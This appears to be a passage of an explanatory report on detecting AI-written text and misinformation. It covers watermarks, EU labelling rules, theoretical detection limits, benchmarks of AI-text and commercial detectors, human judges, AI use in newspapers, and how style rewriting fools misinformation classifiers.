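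Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. A model normally uses a random number to choose between words that would fit equally well, such as "overcast" and "grey". With this watermark, the key and the preceding few words determine the choice instead, without a list of favoured words. The choices still look random, but someone with the key can check whether they match the key. The statistical test differs from the z formula, but it also gives greater confidence for longer text.

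### Which texts carry a watermark

A watermark identifies only text from models whose developers apply it. Each developer has its own key, so Anthropic's can't be used to detect text from Google's Gemini. Text without a watermark may still have come from a model. Sadasivan and colleagues concluded in 2023 that watermarks could prevent misuse only if all the major models had them, because producers could otherwise switch to a model without one.

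The European Union now requires something close to that. Its AI Act obliges providers of systems that generate text, audio, images or video to mark the output in a machine-readable format. Systems launched on or after 2 August 2026 had to comply from that date (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). Providers of older systems had until 2 December (European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). That grace period has now expired, and providers that don't comply risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). California's new transparency law covers only images, video and audio, not text (Barnes & Thornburg, *Anthropic is now watermarking Claude’s text*).

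A voluntary code of practice describes how to comply with the European duty. By 18 November, 103 organisations had signed the section for providers. The European Commission's list includes Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but not the Chinese developers Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Companies that do not sign are still bound by the law. Short texts remain a problem even for companies that sign. In an interview relayed by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, said that watermarking reduces quality only in very short texts. She said the threshold is 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, and that the drafters discussed it with major providers.

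Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 models with text watermarks, although six older ones may not carry them reliably if the user changes certain settings. Fact-checkers and news organisations can apply for access to the detection tool, which is still in private preview. The thousands of articles that the French advertising agency produced with Claude would be good candidates for checking because news articles are long.

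The agency's obvious response would be to switch to an open-weight model. Whoever runs a downloaded model controls the software that picks each token and can leave the watermark out, whatever the law requires of the developer. Watermarks are therefore most useful against producers who use the big commercial services for convenience. Developers of those services could also store everything their models write and search it for matches to a suspicious text, but Sadasivan and colleagues warn that storing conversations could seriously compromise users' privacy.

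### The impossibility argument

If a model wrote exactly as people do and left no watermark, no detector could do better than guess. Sadasivan and colleagues worked out how well the best possible detector could do when the two kinds of writing are merely similar:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

Total variation distance (TV) measures how much human and machine text differ. To calculate it, one would take the difference, ignoring its sign, between the probability that a person writes a given text and the probability that a model does, add up these differences for every possible text, and halve the total. TV is 0 if people and models are equally likely to write each text, and 1 if they never produce the same text.

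A model's probability of producing a text that a detector flags can exceed a person's by at most TV, whichever texts the detector flags. So the true positive rate can't exceed the false positive rate plus TV. Plotting that limit and calculating the area under the curve gives the formula.

For TV = 0.2, the limit is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. The same reasoning limits how many machine-written texts a detector can catch while wrongly flagging 1% of human ones:

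| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Highest true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.89 | 0.994 | 90% |

The last column is more discouraging than the AUROC. If TV is 0.2 and 10,000 of a million posts are machine-written, the best possible detector with a 1% false positive rate would catch at most 2,100 of the machine-written posts and wrongly flag 9,900 human-written ones.

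The inequality is a theorem and holds for any two sources of text, but it is uncertain whether TV is small in practice and whether it shrinks as models improve. Sadasivan and colleagues assume that it does shrink, and support this with experiments on tiny models trained on artificial data and on four sizes of GPT-2. In the GPT-2 experiment, they had to collapse the whole vocabulary into five groups of tokens, because there are otherwise far too many possible texts to measure TV. TV fell as the models grew in both experiments, but neither is strong evidence about today's chatbots, which aren't trained only to imitate human writing. Anthropic still lists habits that give AI text away, including overusing the word "quietly".

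Detectors' results can also put a lower limit on TV. Zhou and colleagues' detector reached an AUROC of 0.954 on the RAID texts, which would be impossible if TV were below about 0.7. This limit applies to GPT-4 and to texts much longer than a typical post. TV could be much smaller if a producer trained a model to imitate one community.

### Judging accounts instead of posts

Chakraborty and colleagues accept the inequality but argue that judging detection from a single text is too pessimistic. A social media account may have hundreds of posts. If one source wrote them all independently, the distance between a collection of human posts and a collection of machine posts approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of posts grows, so detection fails only if human and machine text are exactly the same. The number of posts needed for a given AUROC grows roughly with 1/TV², so halving the single-post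 distance means collecting about four times as many.

A detector that misses about four in five machine-written posts can still be very good at judging accounts. The best detector for TV = 0.2 flags 21% of machine-written posts and 1% of human ones. Over 50 posts, a machine account would average 10.5 flags and a human account 0.5. A rule that calls an account automated if it has at least four flags would catch 99.6% of machine accounts and misclassify 0.16% of human ones.

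Watermark evidence also accumulates across posts. A 25-token post with 70% of its tokens on the favoured list has a z-score of only 2, but eight such posts from the same account contain 200 tokens and have a combined z-score of 5.7.

When Chakraborty and colleagues gave a simple classifier two texts from the same kind of source instead of one, its AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.97. If the scores followed bell curves, combining two independent ones would raise the AUROC only to about 0.81, so something else in the set-up may have helped. The general finding that more text makes detection easier is more secure, since they also found that several detectors improved as the texts got longer.

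Real posts are seldom independent. Chakraborty and colleagues also prove a weaker result for related samples, such as sentences on the same topic, but it requires more samples. A detector can also misjudge the same person repeatedly, which is a more serious problem for platforms. Suppose someone's plain style leads the detector to flag 10% of their posts instead of 1%. The four-flag rule would then misclassify that person as a machine 75% of the time, and checking more posts would make the mistake more likely. A platform would need to test its rule on the full posting histories of real people, especially those who write in a second language or post formulaic announcements.

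The argument also depends on the assumption that an account's posts are either all human-written or all machine-written. A producer can mix in human-written posts. A producer willing to run more accounts can also spread the machine-written posts so thinly that no account has enough to judge. Platforms can respond by pooling posts from accounts that seem to work together, but they then need other evidence that the same operation runs those accounts.

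## How AI-text detectors perform on new models and disguised text

An older belief is that the best detector of a language model's writing is the model itself. It comes from work on Grover, a model that wrote news articles on request. In *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) trained Grover and several other models to tell Grover's articles from human-written ones, using 5,000 of each, then tested them on new articles. Grover labelled 92% correctly, while the best of the others labelled 73% correctly.

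Grover kept its articles coherent by excluding the least likely words at each step, whereas people occasionally use such words. If the excluded words have a combined probability of 4% at each step, only about one in 3,500 human-written texts of 200 tokens would contain none of them. Grover could detect their absence because it assigned much the same probabilities as the model that generated the text. But its accuracy fell below 81% when the generator was a larger version of Grover than the detector. Detection was no better than guessing when the detector had at most 256 examples of the generator's articles and none from a related model.

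A later benchmark, *RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), tested 12 detectors on more than six million texts from 11 models, at a time when many developers advertised accuracy of 99% or more. Unfamiliar models, changes in how a model chose its words, and deliberate alterations to the text all easily fooled the detectors. *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models*, by Tufts, Zhao and Li, found similar weaknesses in seven detectors, particularly when they had to keep false alarms low. All these results are now dated, because both the language models and the detectors have changed a great deal.

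### Fifteen models judge each other

The broadest recent comparison is by Yuan and colleagues, who used the same 15 models to write the machine texts and to judge them. Each model answered the same 1,000 requests. The researchers calculated F1 scores separately for each writing model, using an even mix of its 1,000 answers and the same 1,000 human texts.

| Detectors | Mean F1 score | Human texts wrongly flagged | Missed: text by 2023–early 2024 models | Missed: text by 2024–25 models | Missed: text by 2026 models |
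|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–early 2024 (2 models) | 22.8% | 13.0% | 84.1% | 83.3% | 81.9% |
| 2024–25 (5 models) | 52.5% | 36.5% | 39.9% | 39.6% | 48.1% |
| 2026 (8 models) | 93.1% | 3.6% | 7.2% | 6.1% | 13.4% |

Labelling everything as machine-written would give an F1 score of 67% on an even mix of human and machine text, so even the 2024–25 models were of little practical use. The 2026 models fall into two groups, so a fact-checker's results depend on which one they use. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99.2%, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 98.9%, Qwen3.6 Max 98.1% and Claude Opus 4.7 96.4%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.1 and MiMo V2.5 Pro scored only 82% to 83%.

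Newer models' text is also harder to detect. The 2026 detectors missed about twice as much text by 2026 models as text by 2024–25 models. Across all 15 detectors, Claude Opus 4.7's text was the hardest to recognise and Llama 3.3's was the easiest. But detectors improved faster than the text became harder to detect. The 2024–25 detectors missed 39.6% of text by models of their own generation, while the 2026 detectors missed 13.4%.

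Contrary to the old belief about self-detection, the 2026 models were on average no better at recognising their own text (90.1%) than text by others of their generation (90.4%). Four of the 15 models were significantly better on their own text, and three were significantly worse. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best detector overall, scored lowest on its own writing, at 93.9%. These results don't directly contradict the Grover result, because Zellers and colleagues trained Grover on examples of its own articles, while Yuan and colleagues only asked each model for a verdict. But someone who suspects that ChatGPT wrote a text has no particular reason to choose ChatGPT to check it.

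These results apply only partly to misinformation. The requests resembled school assignments, such as explaining the ideal gas law, and most asked for 150 to 300 words, which is closer to the length of a short news article than a social media post. No one tried to disguise the text. If the newest models' training data included the public human texts, those models' real false positive rate could be higher than the rate in the table. Yuan and colleagues also left out the 2.7% of answers that were missing or unreadable, although a platform would still have to decide what to do with those texts.

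Testing on an even mix of human and model texts also makes detectors look more reliable than they would be where model texts are rare. Suppose 10,000 of a million texts come from 2026 models, and a detector performs at the average level for those models. It would flag 8,660 of them along with 35,640 human texts, so about 20% of its flags would be correct. If a quarter of the texts came from models, 89% of its flags would be correct.

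### Commercial detectors

Companies also sell detectors trained to identify AI text. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested three of them, Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai, along with the old open RoBERTa classifier for GPT-2 text. They collected 1,992 passages that people wrote before 2020 and had four models from 2025 write counterparts of similar length. Each range in the table spans the results for the four models.

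| | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human news articles wrongly flagged | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.3% | 77.8% |
| Machine-written news articles missed | 0–0.3% | 0–1.7% | 0–1.0% | 5.7–14.3% |
| Human product reviews wrongly flagged | 0.5% | 2.4% | 1.7% | 30.6% |
| Machine-written product reviews missed | 0–0.5% | 0.5–5.0% | 0–1.6% | 25.5–51.0% |
| Human reviews under 50 words wrongly flagged | 1.9% | 3.0% | – | 29.5% |
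| Machine-written reviews under 50 words missed | 0–1.5% | 1.5–13.4% | – | 13.4–41.8% |

The news articles in Jabarian and Imas's study averaged about 460 words and the product reviews about 80. The commercial detectors made more mistakes on the shortest reviews, which are the closest thing in the study to social media posts. GPTZero missed as many as 44% of AI-written news snippets under 50 words and Pangram as many as 22%, but these percentages seem to come from only nine snippets per model. Jabarian and Imas left Originality.ai out of the comparison of passages under 50 words because it rejected some of them.

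The table shows the detectors at their best, because Jabarian and Imas tuned each threshold to the texts they were testing, separately for each kind of writing. A platform can do this only if it has many texts whose origin it knows. When Jabarian and Imas instead set every detector's threshold at the midpoint of its scale, Originality.ai missed 37% of the passages by Claude Opus 4, compared with at most 4.3% for any kind of writing in the tuned test. Pangram missed 2.2% at the midpoint and wrongly flagged no human passages.

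Later tests support Pangram's lead, at least on unaltered text. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) ranked seven detectors by an overall accuracy score and gave Pangram 0.982, GPTZero 0.909 and Originality.ai 0.897. It also found that Originality.ai tended to flag human writing, which was not its main weakness in the midpoint test. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found no errors by Pangram or GPTZero on 200 human texts or on unedited text from recent models. With only 200 human texts, the real false positive rate could still be as high as about 1.5%.

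A test of a wider range of products gave much worse results. In the University of Florida's *Watching the detectors* (2026), Seth Layton, Patrick Traynor and colleagues had models write counterparts of about 6,000 computer security papers from before ChatGPT, then ran both sets through five popular commercial detectors. False positive rates ranged from 0.05% to 68.6%, and the detectors missed between 0.3% and 99.6% of the machine-written papers. Only two of the five did well, so commercial detectors can't be assumed to be reliable.

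Screening is cheap, but dealing with the flagged posts is expensive. Jabarian and Imas calculated an average fee of 0.16 cents per short passage for Pangram, which would come to $1,600 for a million posts. If 1% of those posts were machine-written and Pangram performed as it did on very short reviews, it would flag about 9,900 of them and 18,500 human posts. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms. When the researchers allowed almost no false positives across their whole collection, Pangram still missed only about 1% of most models' text, but they did not report how much more machine-written text it would miss among the shortest passages under such a limit.

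### Political posts and other languages

Reviews are a poor test of how well detectors handle political argument. In *When Detection Fails*, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) simulated a reasonably capable influence operation, using four models from 2024 to produce 505,159 posts on 11 contentious topics, including Brexit, abortion and the war in Ukraine. A classifier trained on posts from the same models reached up to 99% accuracy on their ordinary output, which was longer than real posts and full of emojis and hashtags.

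The researchers then adapted the models to imitate real social media posts. Most of the differences in style disappeared, and accuracy dropped sharply even when the classifier had trained on examples from the adapted models. Detectors without such examples did especially badly, and defenders normally have none because an operation has no reason to share its private model. The experiment illustrates the impossibility argument in practice. The study included no detectors from after mid-2025, so the newest ones might do better, but newer models might also imitate people better.

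Some detectors also do worse in languages other than English. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, found that Binoculars caught only 15% of machine-written texts in a test of other languages, so they judged it not worth running on non-English pages. An open version of Pangram did well enough for them to use on every language, though they corrected separately for its errors in English and in other languages. The Apertus developers could not get text in less widely spoken languages past free detectors, which also suggests that the problem is with particular detectors rather than whole languages.

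### Mixed writing

Many texts are written partly by a person and partly by a model, so a yes-or-no label does not suit them. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on abstracts of scholarly papers. Neither flagged any of the originals from 2013 to 2015, which people wrote without a chatbot. After a model lightly edited them, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%. For the edited abstracts from 2023 to 2025, the figures were 80% and 49%, although some of those originals may already have contained machine-written text.

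Whether these flags are mistakes depends on the rule being enforced. A model did change the text, but the ideas and most of the structure came from a person. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) describes the enforcement problem for peer review. A platform that allowed people to use a model to polish their posts but not to generate them would have the same problem.

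Some detectors offer a third label, "mixed", but it is less reliable. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found very low false positive rates for "AI" labels from both GPTZero and Pangram. For GPTZero, the rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" and lower-confidence labels. The rate was also higher per applicant than per essay, because each applicant submitted several essays. Platforms that judge accounts by their posts would have to allow for the same effect.

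People who write in a second language have more reason to ask a model to correct or translate their work, so these flags are more likely to affect them. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* raises this risk for English learners who translate with AI. Jabarian and Imas reported errors by kind of text, not by the writer's first language, so a platform can't assume that a false positive rate of 0.1% on news applies equally to native and non-native writers. The platform would need to test that before punishing anyone based on a detector's result.

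### Disguised text

Rewriting machine-written text to look human can make it much harder to detect, but the effect depends on the rewriting and the detector. Jabarian and Imas found that GPTZero missed about half or more of most kinds of text disguised by software. Originality.ai missed about 5% of longer disguised texts and up to 21% of shorter ones, while Pangram caught nearly all the longer ones.

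Pangram did much worse in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, published a year later, where both it and GPTZero missed more than 96% of disguised abstracts. The two studies show that a detector can withstand one disguise and fail almost completely against another, but they do not prove that disguises have improved, because they used different texts. In the University of Florida test, a trivial change to the wording made even the two good detectors much less reliable.

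A detector's high score on unaltered text therefore mainly indicates how well it catches producers who make no effort to hide. The language-model refusal messages that networks of Twitter accounts posted in 2023 suggest that there are many such producers, but some influence operators already ask models to remove the signs of automated writing. Detectors will most often miss the more careful operators, so a platform that counts only what it detects will underestimate them.

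### What people notice

Most readers are little better than chance at recognising AI-written text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises earlier work in which 4,600 participants judged whether self-descriptions were written by a person or by AI, with 50% to 52% accuracy. In another study, which used text from GPT-3, training raised accuracy only to about 55%. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, includes more recent experiments with similar results. In one, university lecturers recognised 57% of machine-written academic texts and 64% of human ones. In Dawkins and colleagues' study, the 250 participants were correct about 54% of the time when the posts came from an adapted model.

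Loth and colleagues asked participants separately about a text's source and its truth. People who said they were familiar with fake news were more accurate about both the source (a correlation of 0.35) and the truth (0.29), but familiarity accounted for only about 12% of the variation between people in accuracy about the source. Participants improved over their first 15 to 20 items, but after about 30 their accuracy fell and they increasingly called items fake. Moderators who review hundreds of posts a day might well tire in the same way, though the experiment did not include professional moderators.

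Experience with language models makes a much larger difference to how well people spot machine-written text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired nine people to judge non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words. The four who seldom used models or never wrote with them flagged 57% of the machine-written articles and 52% of the human ones, yet rated their confidence at 4 out of 5. The five who often wrote with models flagged 93% of the machine-written articles and about 4% of the human ones. Over 300 articles, half of them machine-written, the majority vote of these five was wrong once.

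The inexperienced readers took any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of AI. The experienced ones knew which words models overuse, and also looked for formulaic structure and vague, optimistic endings. Disguising the text did not remove all these signs. When OpenAI's o1-Pro wrote the articles and tried to make them look human, the experienced readers' majority vote still caught all 30. Pangram caught 27, GPTZero 14, Fast-DetectGPT 7 and Binoculars 2.

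The five readers were chosen for their likely skill, since one had already done very well and the researchers recruited the other four to match that reader's background. Even so, one of the five caught only five of o1-Pro's 30 ordinary articles and none of the disguised ones. The models all date from 2024, and a reader who has learned which words one model overuses may have to learn a new set for the next. At $2 per reader, a five-reader vote on one article costs $10, compared with an average fee of about two cents for Pangram in Jabarian and Imas's test. A fact-checker investigating one suspicious website could afford $10 an article, but a platform screening a million posts could not. The study also doesn't show how well such readers would judge a 20-word post.

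### Machine-written text in honest news

Even a perfect detector would help against misinformation only to the extent that honest writers don't use models, and many now do. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) ran Pangram on 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online in summer 2025. Pangram labelled 5.2% of the articles as machine-written and another 3.9% as mixed.

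Some of the researchers work for Pangram, but false alarms can't explain much of this total. Pangram flagged only five of 5,029 opinion pieces published before December 2022, when ChatGPT had only just been released. At that rate, fewer than 200 of the roughly 17,000 flagged newspaper articles would be mistakes.

Pangram flagged machine writing in 1.7% of articles at newspapers with a circulation above 100,000, and in 9.3% at smaller ones. Weather reports had the highest rates and war coverage some of the lowest. It flagged 31% of articles in languages other than English, most of which were in Spanish. To check whether translation software might explain this, the researchers translated 300 English articles into 12 languages. Translation tended to hide machine writing from the detector rather than produce false alarms. At *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal*,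 Pangram flagged 4.6% of opinion pieces in the summer of 2025, compared with 0.7% of other articles. Many of the flagged opinion pieces were by guests, including senators, chief executives and Nobel laureates.

The wider web has changed even more. Visokay and colleagues examined 5.1 million pages from 2019 to 2026 with two detectors and corrected for the detectors' errors. They estimate that 24% of pages contained machine-written or machine-edited text in August 2026, and that the share had been rising by about eight percentage points a year since early 2025. The share was 11.6% on the best-connected sites, such as those of the European Union and the *Financial Times*, and 27.5% on the least connected, which mostly belong to small businesses and local organisations, such as a dog-walking service in Louisville and a French roofing contractor. Millions of harmless sites are both obscure and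 partly machine-written, so these two traits together are not enough to identify a fake news site.

Newspapers rarely tell readers when a model helped write an article. Russell and colleagues checked 200 articles from different newspapers that had been flagged for AI use, and only seven disclosed it. Since it is normal for legitimate publishers not to disclose AI use, a missing disclosure isn't a sign of deceit.

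Machine authorship is still a sign that an article may be inaccurate. The researchers manually reviewed 100 articles with each label and found false or unsupported claims, such as invented quotations and wrong dates, in 41% of the machine-written articles and 5% of the human-written ones. Part of the gap may come from small newsrooms, which rely most on models and have few editors. Most articles with errors would still be human-written, because human-written articles are far more common. In 1,000 newspaper articles with the same mix, about 21 of the 52 machine-written articles and 45 of the 909 human-written ones would have an error, leaving aside the mixed articles.

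Deceit is another matter, because careless publishers and dishonest ones use the same tools. Imagine 100,000 articles, of which 1,000 come from disinformation campaigns that use models for 90% of their writing. Even with a detector that never makes a mistake, the value of a flag falls quickly as honest use grows:

| Honest articles that contain machine-written text | Deceptive articles flagged | Honest articles flagged | Share of flagged articles that are deceptive |
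|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 900 | 990 | 47.6% |
| 9% | 900 | 8,910 | 9.2% |
| 24% | 900 | 23,760 | 3.6% |

The numbers of deceptive articles are invented, but the direction of the change does not depend on them. Better detectors can't reverse it, because the detector already classified every honest article in the table correctly.

Authorship matters more when the deception is pretending to be a person. Astroturfing operations, for example, use fake accounts to create the appearance of popular support. Their posts may contain nothing for fact-checkers to correct, but evidence that one model wrote for hundreds of supposedly unconnected citizens could expose the operation. However, these campaigns rely on short posts, which are harder to detect, and an operation that adapts a private model to write them can avoid most of the signs that detectors look for.

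## Recognising false content from its wording

Misinformation classifiers set authorship aside and judge from an article's wording whether it is false.

### What a classifier learns

A misinformation classifier learns in the same way as a trained AI-text detector, but from articles that fact-checkers or other raters have labelled true or false. A simple classifier gives each word a weight, adds up the weights of the words in an article, and converts the total into a probability that the article is false. During training, it adjusts the weights to reduce its errors on the labelled articles. More elaborate classifiers use a small language model such as BERT or RoBERTa. Both kinds use whatever best separates the articles labelled true from those labelled false, which is often style, publisher or subject, and neither checks any facts.

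*Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets* (Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues, 2021) examined a classifier trained on headlines from FakeNewsNet, a widely used collection of fact-checked articles. The words that counted most towards "unreliable" included "trump", "brad", "pitt" and "jenner", while those that counted most towards "reliable" included "season", "awards" and "the". Many of the false stories in the collection were celebrity clickbait, so a famous name was a useful clue. The headline classifier reached about 78% accuracy, only three points below a BERT classifier that also used the article text.

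The same researchers trained RoBERTa on a collection in which each article is labelled with its publisher's reliability rating. It classified 97% of articles correctly when the training data included the same publishers, but only 80% on average when the publishers were new. The labels were sometimes wrong. For example, a correct *Daily Mail* report that the politician Roy Moore was suing the comedian Sacha Baron Cohen was labelled unreliable because the newspaper was rated unreliable.

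Many other collections have similar flaws. *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation* (Thibault, Curtis and colleagues, 2024) found 12 in which the 40 most frequent words predicted the labels suspiciously well. In one collection of tweets, "pfizer" and "michigan" consistently appeared in tweets labelled false, while "marijuana" and "terrorism" always appeared in tweets labelled true. A classifier could score well on such data by relying on these words and still be useless on later news.

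### Restating a falsehood soberly

Suppose that the new water pipes in Eastmere, an invented town, contain no lead. Someone posts:

"They're POISONING our kids! The mayor KNEW for months that Eastmere's new pipes leak lead and said NOTHING!!!"

A language model asked for the style of a news agency could turn this into:

"The mayor of Eastmere knew for several months that new pipes were releasing lead into the town's drinking water but did not tell residents."

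A water test would refute both versions equally well, but the second version lacks the capitals, exclamation marks and appeal to parents that a classifier may have used to flag the first.

Wu, Guo and Hooi (2023), in *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing*, tested 13 detectors on false articles that GPT-3.5 had rewritten in the style of CNN and true ones it had rewritten in the style of the *National Enquirer*, an American tabloid. RoBERTa's F1 score, averaged over the true and false classes, fell from 87% to 76% on political news checked by PolitiFact and from 74% to 71% on celebrity news checked by GossipCop. It fell from 82% to 52% on LUN, which mixes reliable news with satire, hoaxes and propaganda. The largest drop, 38 points, was for Llama 2, a general language model not specially trained for the task.

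A misinformation producer usually has little to gain from making other people's true articles look like tabloid stories, but that half of the changes may have done much of the damage. Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026), in *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, gave three small open-weight models from 2023 and 2024 articles that GPT-3.5 had rewritten in different tones. Sensational and emotional versions cut accuracy to between 58% and 83% of its original level. Neutral and objective versions did little harm, and slightly improved accuracy on celebrity news. The researchers did not separate errors on true articles from errors on false ones, so we don't know how many soberly written false articles the models missed.

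The researchers also tested the models on the CNN and *National Enquirer* rewrites and similar ones. In the worst cases on LUN, accuracy fell to about 40%, which is worse than chance, yet the models remained roughly 95% confident. A platform that sent only low-confidence verdicts to human reviewers would miss most of these mistakes.

### ChatGPT's falsehoods in 2023

Chen and Shu (2023), in *Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected?*, tested whether ChatGPT's wording made the same falsehood harder to recognise. They had ChatGPT paraphrase some false items written by people, rewrite others to be more convincing in a "serious, calm and informative" style, and expand the opening sentences of others into news stories. To check that the meaning had survived, they plotted numerical representations of the texts' meaning and found that the human and machine versions mostly overlapped.

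Ten people recruited online and several language models then judged whether items were factual. The table shows the share of false items based on PolitiFact's collection that they recognised as false. The models reasoned step by step before answering, which improved their results.

| Version | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | 40.7% | 39.9% | 62.6% |
| Paraphrased | 38.4% | 32.5% | 56.0% |
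| Rewritten to be more convincing | 24.2% | 28.0% | 53.6% |
| Expanded from the opening sentences | 21.4% | 23.3% | 41.6% |

Paraphrasing false stories made little difference to how well people recognised them, but more extensive rewriting did make a difference. The expanded stories are the weakest comparison because ChatGPT had to invent most of each article, which changed the content as well as the style. The effect also varied by subject. On celebrity stories, GPT-4 recognised between 25% and 30% of the false items whether a person or ChatGPT had worded them.

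Both people and models did worst on stories that ChatGPT made up when simply asked to write a piece of news. People recognised 9.6% of these as false, GPT-4 recognised 10% and GPT-3.5 recognised none. Such stories contain false details, like names, dates and quotations, that look normal.

The test included no true model-written items, so a judge who called everything false would have scored 100%. The low scores could mean that people and models found ChatGPT's style trustworthy in general. They don't show how well people or models could tell ChatGPT's true stories from its false ones.

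*Fighting Fire with Fire* (Lucas, Uchendu and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 on both genuine and deceptive texts. Without special training, the model judged 68–72% correctly. Its accuracy held up on data unlike the customised detectors' training data, while the detectors' accuracy declined. Wu and colleagues' results fit this pattern. Their RoBERTa classifier beat GPT-3.5 by 18 points on unaltered PolitiFact articles, but by only two on LUN, where the test articles came from unfamiliar publishers. A general model was therefore the safer choice for unfamiliar news, although GPT-3.5 still got about three items in ten wrong.

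### Mistaking machine style for falsity

Retraining classifiers on machine-written fakes can backfire. Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023), in *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models*, trained ten classifiers on true news by people and on false news by both people and ChatGPT. On celebrity news, the classifiers caught at least 98% of ChatGPT's fakes but only 56–78% of those by people. When the researchers had ChatGPT paraphrase true articles, the classifiers accepted only 24–58% of the paraphrases as true, so they had partly learned to recognise ChatGPT's writing.

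This mistake would harm honest publishers, since about 9% of American newspaper articles contained machine-written text in summer 2025, according to Pangram's labels. At the rate it flagged the paraphrases, the worst of the ten classifiers would flag three-quarters of those articles, even if every fact in them were correct.

Adding paraphrased true articles to the training data largely stopped the classifiers from labelling such articles as fake. They then correctly classified 89–95% of the paraphrased true celebrity news and detected 6 to 13 percentage points more of the human-written fakes.

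Su, Cardie and Nakov (2023), in *Adapting Fake News Detection to the Era of Large Language Models*, showed that the direction of the error depends on who wrote the training articles. They trained RoBERTa on different mixtures and tested it on true and false articles by both people and ChatGPT:

| True articles in training | False articles in training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| By people | By people | Fairly even accuracy on all four kinds of article |
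| By people | By ChatGPT | Passed most human-written fakes as true |
| Half by each | By people | Caught only 20% of ChatGPT's fakes |
| Half by each | By ChatGPT | Caught only 26% of human-written fakes |
| By ChatGPT | By people | Caught only 4% of ChatGPT's fakes |

In the last row, the classifier treated machine style as a sign of truth. A classifier could acquire this bias if its developers collected true stories from newsrooms that use language models and false ones from old archives. The researchers recommend training only on human-written articles when the share of future articles written by machines is unknown. That advice is based on text from ChatGPT in 2023, and newer models may write differently enough that it no longer applies.

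### Detectors as new as the writer

In *Many Ways to Be Fake* (2026), Wang, Koneru and colleagues repeated the test with newer models, both to generate false articles and to detect them. They created 6,798 false articles, mostly with GPT-5 mini, from claims that the fact-checking site Snopes had already judged. Some articles made a false central claim, while others distorted a true one. Each detector labelled every article real or fake. The table shows the share of false articles that each detector labelled fake, averaged over two ways of polishing the articles.

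| How the article was made | GPT-4o | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented from a topic | 11% | 66% | 91% |
| Built around a false claim | 29% | 88% | 95% |
| Modelled on a real article | 13% | 62% | 76% |
| True claim, invented context | 1% | 51% | 74% |
| True claim, mismatched context | 2% | 45% | 65% |
| True claim, slightly altered | 2% | 49% | 63% |

GPT-4o, which is older than the model that wrote the articles, GPT-5 mini, missed nearly everything. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash are newer than GPT-5 mini, and Gemini caught over 90% of the articles in the first two rows. Wholly invented stories have therefore become much easier to detect, but falsehoods placed among accurate details are still difficult. Even Gemini missed more than a third of the slightly altered claims. Adding true statements to an article or polishing its style made detection harder than adding fabricated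 quotes and citations did, perhaps because invented authorities give a detector more signs of fabrication. Both of the better detectors are about a year old, and the latest models may do better.

Some of the improvement may be illusory. The test again included no true articles, so the newer models could simply be more likely to label any article false. They may also have learned Snopes's verdicts from their training data. *Beyond Belief* (2026) reduces that risk by testing models on events that happened after their training data ended. Wang and colleagues also didn't include human-written versions of the same falsehoods, so their results don't show whether machine wording still gives a producer an advantage over good human writing.

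Tests on true articles show that some newer models have their own biases. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (Lai, 2026) tested four models on true stories from the GossipCop collection. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrongly labelled entertainment news as fake 10.1 percentage points more often than hard news, and GPT-5.2 did so 8.8 points more often. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash showed no comparable difference. Rewriting the entertainment stories in a hard-news style had only small and inconsistent effects, so the errors seem to come from the subject itself. In a sample of the errors, models treated claims about people's private lives as impossible to verify and discounted entertainment journalism as a genre.

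Telling DeepSeek to act as an entertainment fact-checker roughly halved its false alarms without detectably reducing how many fakes it caught. The same instruction barely helped GPT-5.2. Understandable suspicion of gossip can mean dismissing true stories. For example, the *National Enquirer* broke the story of the American politician John Edwards's affair after the mainstream press had declined to pursue it.

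### Training on restyled articles

Developers can make a classifier less dependent on style by showing it the same story in several styles. Wu and colleagues built a system called SheepDog that does this. For each training article, GPT-3.5 writes a sober version and a sensational one. The classifier judges all three, and training minimises:

total penalty = error on the original + disagreement between versions + error in naming the faults

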